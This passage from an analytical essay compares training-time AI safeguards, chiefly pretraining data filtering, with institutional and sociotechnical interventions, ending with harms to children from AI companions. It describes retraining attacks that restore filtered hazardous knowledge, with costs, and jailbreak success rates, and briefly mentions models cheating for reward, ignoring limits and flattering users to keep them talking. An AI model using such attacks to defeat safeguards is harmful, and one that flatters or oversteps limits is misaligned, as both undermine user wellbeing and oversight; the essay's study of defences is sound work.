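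O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pre-training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best of these, a method called circuit breaking that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

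An attack that is ten times harder can still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such attack takes close to 10 hours on a single specialised chip, or about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker, but thought that the need for suitable data might. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because an attacker would need to collect the scientific papers but not write test questions about them. However, dangerous instructions may be much harder to find than the harmless substitutes used in the experiment.

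The attack also shows a gap in the European rules. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and therefore about 0.06% as much computing power. Someone who modified a large commercial model with the same proportion of computing power would have to use about 600 times as much before the one-third rule gave them a model provider's duties.

### Later experiments

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic obtained a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, when they removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtered model answered 30.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced accuracy above chance by a third, though neither model knew much about the subject. At that filter setting, the model's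 useful abilities didn't fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in testing can do badly in use. One of their classifiers was the best of six at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless. When they used it as a second check on the real training data, the model's score on the weapons questions went up slightly. They suspected the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. They didn't test whether retraining could restore the lost knowledge.

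In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the result. Both effects grew as the models got bigger, which is encouraging for filtering much larger ones.

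Critics had worried that removing information about a danger from a model's training data would leave the model unable to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the model learning to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the same model was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed several subjects would struggle to set different rules for each. Removing whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

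Every filter makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their alternative lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but steers that knowledge into a small group of parameters and deletes them after training. They tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the knowledge, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. The new method struck a better balance than strict filtering between removing biology and keeping everything else, but required about 6% more computing power. A developer could also keep two versions, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one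 without it for everyone else.

The least encouraging results come from biology. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. Retraining even the largest model on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

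*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by repeatedly adjusting the model during pre-training to make it worse at predicting text on a chosen subject, in this case medicine. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but a twentyfold increase would raise the cost of an $80 attack to only $1,600.

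These experiments support intervening at training rather than suppressing knowledge afterwards, at least for models with published weights. They don't show that filtering would stop a competent attacker. Filtering probably gives more protection against people who lack the skill to retrain a model or the patience to collect the data, and there may be many more of them than competent attackers.

### What filtering did not prevent

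A model can use information it never learned in training if someone supplies it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without those abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

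O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage with a search tool could simply read it. That is a fair reply when one passage contains the answer, but it is less reassuring when the answer requires combining twenty papers that a beginner would struggle to understand, because a capable model could combine them for the beginner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists online search among the ways a model can regain abilities that its training left out. The more a product relies on web search, the less its developer can control the information available to it by choosing the training data.

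Filtering also seems to work poorly on tendencies, as opposed to knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to explain how to modify a virus, but can be rude without any particular knowledge. This gives some reason to doubt a proposal by Chen and colleagues to remove papers about deception and sabotage, which they hope would make models less inclined to deceive. Such filtering might keep a model from learning particular methods but leave it just as inclined to deceive.

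O'Brien and colleagues also failed to improve on filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added the rewritten documents to the training data. The models' scores on the sensitive questions often rose. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Safeguards before and after training

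Even people who place "upstream" within AI development use the word for different stages. O'Brien and colleagues mainly contrast choosing the training data with the post-training that follows. An engineer who builds a filter for a chatbot's answers could call both upstream. McDermid and colleagues also include filters in upstream safety when they are part of a model developer's general safety framework. To a hospital that buys the finished chatbot, all of these measures are upstream in the supply chain.

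Bengio and colleagues review the safeguards at each stage:

| Stage | Safeguard | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Selecting the data | Keeping out broad areas of dangerous knowledge | Filtering errors, and less effect on narrow behaviours |
| Post-training | Rewarding answers that people prefer | Teaching generally helpful behaviour | Can teach the model to flatter or deceive |
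| Post-training | Training against known attacks | Making misuse harder | People keep finding new attacks |
| Post-training | Unlearning | Targeting particular harmful abilities | Often easy to undo, and can damage other abilities |
| Deployment | Filters on requests and answers | Reducing both accidents and misuse | Extra computing cost, and some attacks get through |
| Deployment | Human oversight | Decisions where a mistake could do serious harm | People trust the system too much or can't keep up with it |

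Later safeguards do better than the earliest one on some measures. Bengio and colleagues describe filters on requests and answers as very effective, although these filters are the last safeguard before the user. They also report that attacks on leading models succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate when the attacker has ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 40%.

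They recommend considering several layers of safeguards together, because each one sometimes fails. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 90% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches 90% of the answers that get past the training. Only 1% of the requests then succeed. But the two layers may share a weakness, such as a language that neither handles well. If half the requests that get past the training also get past the filter, 5% succeed. Downstream engineers look for this kind of shared weakness, which they call common-mode failure. Because of it, a second safeguard may add much less protection than expected from testing it alone. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can remove the filter, and 10% of requests succeed before the attacker retrains the model.

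The best stage to intervene therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. Later filters can provide much of the protection when the weights are private, but a developer that makes the weights public has to build protection into them. Selecting the training data is one of the few methods that survive moderate retraining. OpenAI used data filtering, among other methods, for the open-weight models it released in 2025, and reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Bengio and colleagues still consider the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards uncertain.

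### Training on Meadows' list

Training comes early in the supply chain, but its place on Meadows' list depends on which system someone wants to change. The table gives four possibilities:

| System | Change | Place on Meadows' list |
|---|---|---|
| A company's data filter | Discarding documents at a lower danger score | Numbers (12th) |
| The AI industry | Requiring every developer to filter its data | Rules (5th) |
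| The supply chain | Telling downstream providers what the model can't do | Information flows (6th) |
| The model | Rewarding honest answers instead of pleasing ones | Goals (3rd) |

Chen and colleagues set their filter to discard documents that scored above 0.939. Moving that threshold would still count as changing a number, even if it kept a dangerous subject out of thousands of products. A law requiring all developers to filter would change a rule, but if it accepted a poor classifier, it could achieve less than one company's voluntary filter.

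Published model weights also resemble physical structure, which is tenth on Donella Meadows's list of leverage points, because most of the leverage lies in the original design. The developer can't change the copies that other people have downloaded, so it has to get the training data right before release.

The last row is the deepest and the easiest to misread. Changing the rewards in post-training changes the model's goal, but the model is one part of a larger system. The company's goals, such as releasing its next model before a competitor does, stay the same.

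## The case for placing "upstream" at institutions and incentives

Sociotechnical critics of AI safety research begin with the company's goals. A developer that is racing a competitor decides which model to train, how long to test it and when to release it, and the critics expect the race to go on causing harm even if researchers improve the model. Their argument has three parts:

1. AI harms arise from a whole sociotechnical system, and the model is only one component of it.
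2. Competition, funding and law shape what companies train and release.
3. Changing a model therefore leaves the source of the harm in place.

In this argument, "upstream" refers mainly to social level and responsibility, while in the case for acting at training it refers to position in the supply chain. Both sides can therefore be right about what is upstream and still disagree about which changes would prevent more harm.

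### Accidents as failures of control

The most detailed support for the first premise comes from system safety, a branch of engineering known for its work on aircraft and energy. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, developed an accident model called STAMP. As de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control rather than to a broken part or a careless person. Each level of an organisation limits what the level below may do and gets feedback on what happened there, so the two form a balancing loop. Laws and regulators are near the top, and managers, operators and machines are below them.

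Suppose a hospital's software calculates drug doses from a patient's weight, and the hospital's form requires the nurse to enter the weight recorded at admission. A patient who loses 15 kilograms during a long stay then receives too much of the drug. The software's arithmetic is correct and the nurse followed the procedure, but nobody arranged for the software to receive the new weight.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with her warning that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A more reliable component can even make a system more dangerous. Suppose software gets 100 of every 10,000 prescriptions wrong and a pharmacist catches 95 of the errors, so 5 patients receive the wrong drug. A new version makes only 20 errors, but because mistakes are now rare, the pharmacist checks less carefully and catches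 only half of them, so 10 patients receive the wrong drug.

Leveson also distrusts explanations that trace a chain of events back to a "root cause", because they tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake. Dobbe's example is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway in 2016. Tesla said at first that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Federal investigators found that the company had not designed Autopilot to recognise a crossing truck, and that the system's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests preventing that inattention, and either making the car detect such trucks or restricting Autopilot to conditions where its errors can't cause a crash.

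In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on software that scored them for risk. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the software's designers should have treated the families' finances and health as part of the system they were trying to control, which would have shown them the need for a proper way to contest an accusation. This case supports the critics well because even a more accurate score would have left some innocent families with no effective way to object.

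In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe used the same approach to criticise the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as an interface or content filters, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objected that this leaves out the users, their training and their working procedures, and so draws attention away from remedies such as banning a particular use. The experts had found that no method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs, which Dobbe considered a finding about reliability rather than safety. An accurate face-recognition system is dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. A wrong weather forecast, however, seldom endangers an aircraft, because pilots receive new measurements and train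 for sudden changes.

Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can say what a model must never do without knowing how it will be used. In many safety-critical settings, Dobbe would prefer a simpler tool built for one purpose. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but it is less helpful for a model that anyone can download, because no manager sets the procedures for all its users and the model may be the only component common to every use.

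De Troya and colleagues tried Leveson's method on Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Eight people from the city's staff, its ombudsmen and civil society groups helped map how the city uses and governs the software. From their contributions, de Troya and colleagues identified possible hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. Better training data could not remove these hazards, because Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law rather than patterns learned from data. However, the study didn't measure whether removing the hazards would reduce wrong decisions.

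The first premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine where to act. How quickly a car stops depends on its driver, its tyres and the weather, but a carmaker that finds faulty brakes should still replace them.

### What a model can't see

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion about misuse. A phishing email asks someone to click on a link or open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page or the file, which the model has no access to. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests for a persuasive work email come from criminals, and nothing in the requests distinguishes them. Refusing half of the requests at random would stop about 5 criminals and turn away about 495 other people, and the model could be sure of stopping all 10 criminals only by refusing everyone.

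Disinformation raises the same problem. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could still help. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use the model's output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. These defences are downstream of the model, both in time and in the supply chain, so rejecting the model as the place to act doesn't automatically lead to institutions. Their argument about institutions is that outsiders should lead the testing for misuse, because developers have little reason to look hard for it. A developer that discovers how much damage criminals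 could do with its model may be unable to prevent it, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful whatever the user does with it. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to models that cheat to earn a reward. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the best place to act is sometimes the model and sometimes the product or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that aligning models isn't useless.

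The phishing example has weakened since 2024, because models now often work as agents that carry out whole tasks. A model that writes one email has no access to the web page behind the link, but an agent that builds the page, sends the emails and collects the passwords does. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several models. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a company can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's hundreds of requests than by judging each request alone. A company can do this only while it runs the model itself.

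### Competition, money and law

History supports the second premise, that competition, funding and law shape what companies build. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) notes that the internet began as a US military project, and that public research money and tax relief then helped the technology industry grow. Companies and entrepreneurs who profited from that growth later funded AI developers such as OpenAI.

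Law can even affect how a company trains a model. According to Dobbe, US trade restrictions may have left the Chinese developer DeepSeek short of the most powerful chips, so its engineers had to find ways to use less computing power. The details are disputed, but if the account is right, a trade rule changed the design of a model, probably in a way US officials did not intend.

But companies still have some choice, particularly about cheap safeguards. A company could filter its training data as O'Brien and colleagues did without falling behind its rivals. If a safeguard delayed a release by six months, though, a competitor could skip it and take the company's customers. Rules that bind every developer are therefore most valuable for safeguards that are expensive or slow.

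Changing a model often does leave the source of a harm in place, but this matters less than the critics suggest. A measure can prevent a harm without removing its source, as naloxone does with overdose deaths. Changes to models can also lead to changes in institutions, because legislators can more easily require a safeguard once one developer has shown that it is cheap and works. The critics' point is stronger over several generations of models, since a company that fixes one flaw but keeps the same deadlines may well introduce another in its next model.

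### Meadows' list applied to AI

*Five Ps* (Nabavi and Browne, 2022) adapts Meadows' twelve places to intervene into four zones for AI, which resemble the four levels used in sustainability research. The zones are four of the Ps, and the fifth is the problem itself. The paper's example is a social media company whose AI spreads misinformation and extremism.

| Zone, from shallow to deep | What it covers | What the company could do |
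|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Visible features that engineers can adjust | Adjust its algorithms to reduce bias |
| Process | Feedback in how people design, build and use the system | Recruit more diverse teams and train its staff |
| Pathway | Information, rules and power | Set up an ethics review board |
| Purpose | Goals, values and worldviews | Aim for agreement among users instead of engagement |

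Nabavi and Browne judged that most work on "responsible AI" was in the parameter and process zones, and usually let business continue as before. They argued that better moderation would not reduce the spread of misinformation while the company still aimed to maximise engagement, because its algorithms would keep rewarding inflammatory posts.

The company's goal cancels the effect of moderation only if its algorithms make up for all the lost views. Suppose 100 inflammatory posts reach 1,000 people each. If moderators remove 30 and the others keep the same audience, total views fall from 100,000 to 70,000. If the algorithms then show each of the remaining 70 posts to 1,500 people, the total rises to 105,000.

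Nabavi and Browne support their judgement with this illustration and references to other critics, not a count of projects. A count would be difficult anyway, because they say the same model error could be a parameter problem or a purpose problem, depending on how people frame it. They write that the zones are "not part of a fixed hierarchy of change", although they give the purpose zone the most potential to change a system.

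The zones are no better than Meadows' original list at predicting results. An ethics board belongs in the second-deepest zone, but if the chief executive can ignore it, it may change less than a good content filter. Nabavi and Browne themselves describe complaints about "ethics washing", in which companies try to look ethical to avoid regulation. They also say that repairs in the parameter zone take little effort, which may be true of a small adjustment but not of retraining a leading model.

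Their paper appeared in a journal the following year as *Leverage zones in Responsible AI* (2023), and others have since used the framework. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster drew four barriers to responsible AI from earlier research: the belief that technology is neutral, staff without the power to act, organisational culture, and the habit of treating AI as separate modules in a supply chain. The barriers occur in all four zones, and Ruster finds that current technical approaches don't match them. Ruster applies the framework but doesn't test whether deeper changes work better. The supply-chain barrier is also a reason to be careful with the word "upstream", because a developer that sees itself as one link in a chain can leave a harm for the deployer to deal with, while the deployer blames the developer.

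In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) draws on Meadows and other systems thinkers to argue that regulation often fails because companies adapt to it. They may split a product into parts or move some of its functions abroad to stay below a legal threshold. For example, a developer whose next model would exceed the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk by 5% could train it slightly less and avoid the extra duties. Paz's data are about engineering students who drop out of university, so they aren't direct evidence about AI companies. Still, if adaptation is common, the critics' objection to changing models also applies to rules, because a company whose incentives stay the same will look for another way to act on them.

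### Harm from well-behaved models

Better training would not be enough if AI could do great harm even when every model did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they depended on people's participation. If AI outcompetes people in almost every role, that dependence disappears. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages.

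Competition could produce this outcome without anyone planning it. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One keeps human managers and grows by 5% a year, while the other hands its decisions to AI systems that do what it asks, and grows by 10%. After twenty years, the human-run firm's share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to 28%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect the remaining workers by law. The researchers conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

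The process might start before AI systems act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

Some AI safety researchers doubt the scenario, because people who own obedient and honest AI systems could ask where events were leading and change course. But knowing about a danger may not be enough to stop it. A fishing crew that knows the stock will collapse may still keep fishing, because other boats will take whatever it leaves. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the danger would remain even if AI were aligned with its user and developer, and says he knows of no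 good solution.

Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only reinforcing loops, although people could organise to resist. They may also react to what they expect of AI before it arrives, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. These are good reasons not to treat the scenario as a forecast. But Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and argued that AI could weaken resistance too, partly by giving states more influence over culture. The outcome depends on which loops are stronger, and neither side has measured their strength.

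*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a later reply, questions the scenario's assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they already don't, reforms that rely on those corrections may fail from the start.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But other people gained from the aristocrats' decline, so the comparison is reassuring only if someone whose interests matter would gain from humanity's decline.

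*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work of managing a gradual loss of control "downstream", by which it means managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. These measures come after the model in the supply chain, but sociotechnical critics might call them upstream because they act on society-wide conditions.

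### Slow laws and fast models

AI may change faster than institutions can. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, call this the "pacing problem". A legal definition that closely fits today's AI may soon be obsolete, while a broad one leaves companies unsure what the law covers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU passed it in 2024. A developer releasing a new model every six months would have released about six in that time.

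Wagner and colleagues borrow from public health the principle of harm reduction, which means choosing a practical improvement over an ideal that nobody can carry out. They think this favours starting with "soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary and that an industry can revise quickly. More than 600 such frameworks for AI already exist. Soft law is hard to enforce, so Wagner and colleagues would connect it to ordinary law, as US regulators do when they use a private organisation's accreditation standards for health care facilities. Enforcement matters because, with so many frameworks available, a company can choose one with few requirements.

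The pacing problem is smaller for rules that don't describe the technology. If companies must pay for the damage their products cause, the rule covers next year's model as well as this year's, while developers must repeat safety training for each new model. But governments can also remove safeguards quickly. Dobbe notes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Such a decision can't restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has already filtered out of a model.

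### Hazards in the model and the developer's responsibility

Some hazards come from a model's behaviour and would exist in any organisation that used it. A model that ignores limits to finish a task is dangerous even in a well-run company, though such a company may notice the problem sooner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found both a misconfigured test and misaligned model behaviour.

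A law can require developers to prevent such behaviour, but somebody has to know how. If harm is spread evenly across models, the value of a safeguard depends on both:

share of harm prevented = share of models with the safeguard × how often it works

| Situation | Models with the safeguard | How often it works | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good method, few users | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| The same method after a law requires it | 80% | 90% | 72% |
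| Weak method, many users | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| The same method after research improves it | 80% | 60% | 48% |

A law can therefore achieve more than further research where a good method already exists, while research can achieve more where companies already widely use a weak one. The formula doesn't apply to attackers who can choose an unprotected model.

The two camps may also be concerned with the same company. The developer that trains a model may also lobby governments and profit from products whose risks fall on others, much like McKinlay's "manufacturers of illness". Dobbe describes heavy lobbying over the AI Act by non-European technology companies, and cites a report that industry dominates the European bodies writing technical standards for AI. If a law required developers to publish how they filter their training data and to let outsiders test the results, it would change both the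 industry's rules and how models are trained.

The overlap is limited because many harmful systems do not come from large AI developers. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the government itself accused the families, without using general-purpose models.

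## Two AI harms traced to their causes

It is easier to compare changes to models with changes to institutions by taking one harm at a time. Two useful examples are chatbots that hurt children and AI-generated songs that earn fraudulent royalties. For both, people have proposed acting at many points, from the model to the rules of the market. Six questions help to compare the proposals:

1. Which outcome should change?
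2. Where does the system that produces it begin and end?
3. Who can act?
4. How soon would the action work?
5. What would it cost, including any benefits that people would lose?
6. How would others adapt?

A measure may be upstream by time, causal distance, social level, responsibility or supply chain, but none of these answers the six questions.

### Children and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI specialises in them, but people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, cites surveys in which 64% of teenagers used chatbots and a third had used them for things such as emotional support, friendship or intimacy.

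Bernstein calls AI companions a public health problem with three layers of harm. The first is missing safeguards, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm or sexual role play with a child. The second is design that creates attachment. Many companies profit from the time people spend talking, so their chatbots flatter users, invent life stories and may beg them not to leave. The third is the loss of social skills. Children learn these partly from arguments and embarrassment, which they don't get from a companion that is always available and always agrees.

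The largest collection of cases is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026). It covers 1,331 incidents from three public databases, 1,143 of them from the OECD's incident monitor. Each involved AI and at least one person under 18. After a pilot, two researchers independently assigned each incident one harm to the child, one harm to society and one "failure mode", meaning the proximal mechanism most directly involved. They then settled their disagreements.

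| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 779 | 59% | Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Students made fake nude images of classmates |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | A school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun |
| Privacy | 59 | 4% | A company's system leaked children's data |

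A third of the incidents (447) involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Another 409 involved psychological harm, such as compulsive use, and 85 involved physical harm. Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical" and that model testing alone is not enough to anticipate it.

Their figures seem to support the critics who would act on institutions, but partly because of the coding method. When several things went wrong, the researchers recorded the one closest to the harm. Misuse and poor deployment happen after training, so they will usually be closer to the harm done to the child than a flaw in the model is.

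The place where something failed also isn't always the best place to act, as three of the study's cases illustrate. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into nude images. The researchers coded this as malicious use. The girls had never used the app, so controls on their own accounts couldn't have protected them. Jiao and colleagues would instead restrict what the image generator produces. At a school near Baltimore, armed police handcuffed a student over the bag of chips. The researchers recorded a model failure, but the remedy was to have a person check the alert before anyone sent armed police. A 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI persona. Such a conversation can do harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so the researchers recommend assessing whole conversations and bringing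 in a person when a child shows signs of self-harm.

The 15% is therefore not an estimate of how many incidents better models would have prevented. The classifications are also uncertain. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the two coders' agreement on failure modes was 0.67, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions. The incidents also include robots, self-driving cars and video recommendations, so the totals don't measure harm from chatbots. The category closest to companions, excessive reliance or misleadingly human design, has 146 incidents.

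### What incident databases miss

The study found a sharp rise in incidents after 2022, but this doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to each child who used it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The number of reported harms would triple if children used chatbots three times as much, each hour of use became half as harmful, and journalists reported twice as large a share of the harms.

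Reporting to these databases is mostly voluntary, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that people have little incentive to do it. California, however, requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could check the press-based AI Incident Database against better records in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The monthly number of incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of collisions, which made it almost useless for telling whether a given month had many collisions.

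No comparable official record exists for children and AI. Jiao and colleagues also note that slow harms, such as growing dependence, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. The loss of social skills that worries Bernstein could be common yet barely appear in their data.

### Where to act for children

The main options are upstream in different senses. The times in this table are rough estimates.

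| Point of action | Sense of "upstream" | Who can act | How soon | How others could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Supply chain | Model developers | Months | Users move to less restricted models |
| Product design | Causal distance | Chatbot companies | Days if a company chooses, about a year by law | Companies find new ways to keep users talking |
| Age checks | Time | Chatbot companies and app stores | Months | Children lie, borrow accounts or change services |
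| School and platform rules | Social level | Schools and platforms | Weeks | Children use chatbots elsewhere |
| Liability law | Responsibility | Courts and legislatures | Years | Companies settle cases or move abroad |
| Reducing loneliness | Causal distance and social level | Governments, schools and families | Years | Companies compete harder for children's time |

The strongest case is for acting against fake nude images both when they are generated and when they are distributed. Companies can block their apps from undressing photographs of real people, but a student can switch to freely available software that nobody can recall. Schools and social media platforms then have to stop the images spreading. Abraham and colleagues found that reported deepfake incidents fell relative to their model's predictions after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. They found no such effect for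 broad measures such as the EU AI Act. This is only weak evidence for acting on platforms, because the database recorded hardly any deepfake incidents before 2023.

Product design is the strongest candidate for the cause of emotional dependence. Better training could make a model flatter users less and recognise a crisis sooner. Filtering the training data would probably do little, since flattery is a tendency rather than dangerous knowledge. Neither change would stop a company from giving the chatbot a romantic persona, a memory of every conversation and a plea to stay when a child says goodnight. The company can remove all of these with a software update. Bernstein argues that it won't do so alone, because a company with a less addictive product loses users to its competitors. If that is right, changing the design requires a rule that binds every company.

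New York now has such a law. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that it prohibits twelve kinds of unsafe chatbot feature for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The state's attorney general can sue developers, and penalties include shutting a chatbot down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Legislators introduced the bill in January 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its results are still unknown.

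Such laws must define which products they cover, and "companion" may be the wrong category. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published by the state of Virginia, found no meaningful policy distinction between companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not protect a lonely teenager who confides in a homework assistant.

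New York also requires companies to check users' ages. How well this protects children depends on where the excluded ones go. Suppose 1,000 children use a chatbot that seriously harms 1% of them, or 10 children. An age check keeps out 700, and the chatbot harms 3 of the 300 who get past it. If half of the excluded children move to a service with weaker safeguards that harms 2% of them, another 7 are harmed and the total is still 10. If only 100 move, the total falls to 5.

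Bernstein therefore wants Apple and Google to remove rule-breaking chatbots from their American app stores. The stores are a bottleneck for phone apps, but not for chatbots that run in a web browser. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the US technology think tank ITIF instead prefers parental controls and a "child flag", a signal that the user is a minor. Bernstein replies that children routinely get around parental controls and companies have little reason to enforce them.

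### Bans, recalls and loneliness

Bernstein's larger proposal is to regulate companions somewhat like drugs. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Since many companions are already on the market, a regulator would also need the power to recall them. Carmakers carry out some recalls by updating software remotely, and a chatbot company could do the same. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but Bernstein thinks manufacturers cooperate because a regulator could force them to.

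This would work well for missing safeguards, because a regulator can test within weeks how a chatbot responds to a child who mentions self-harm. It would work much less well for the loss of social skills, because even a year-long trial couldn't show whether a 12-year-old who confides in a chatbot will have close friends at 20. A regulator would have to approve products without that evidence or keep them off the market for years.

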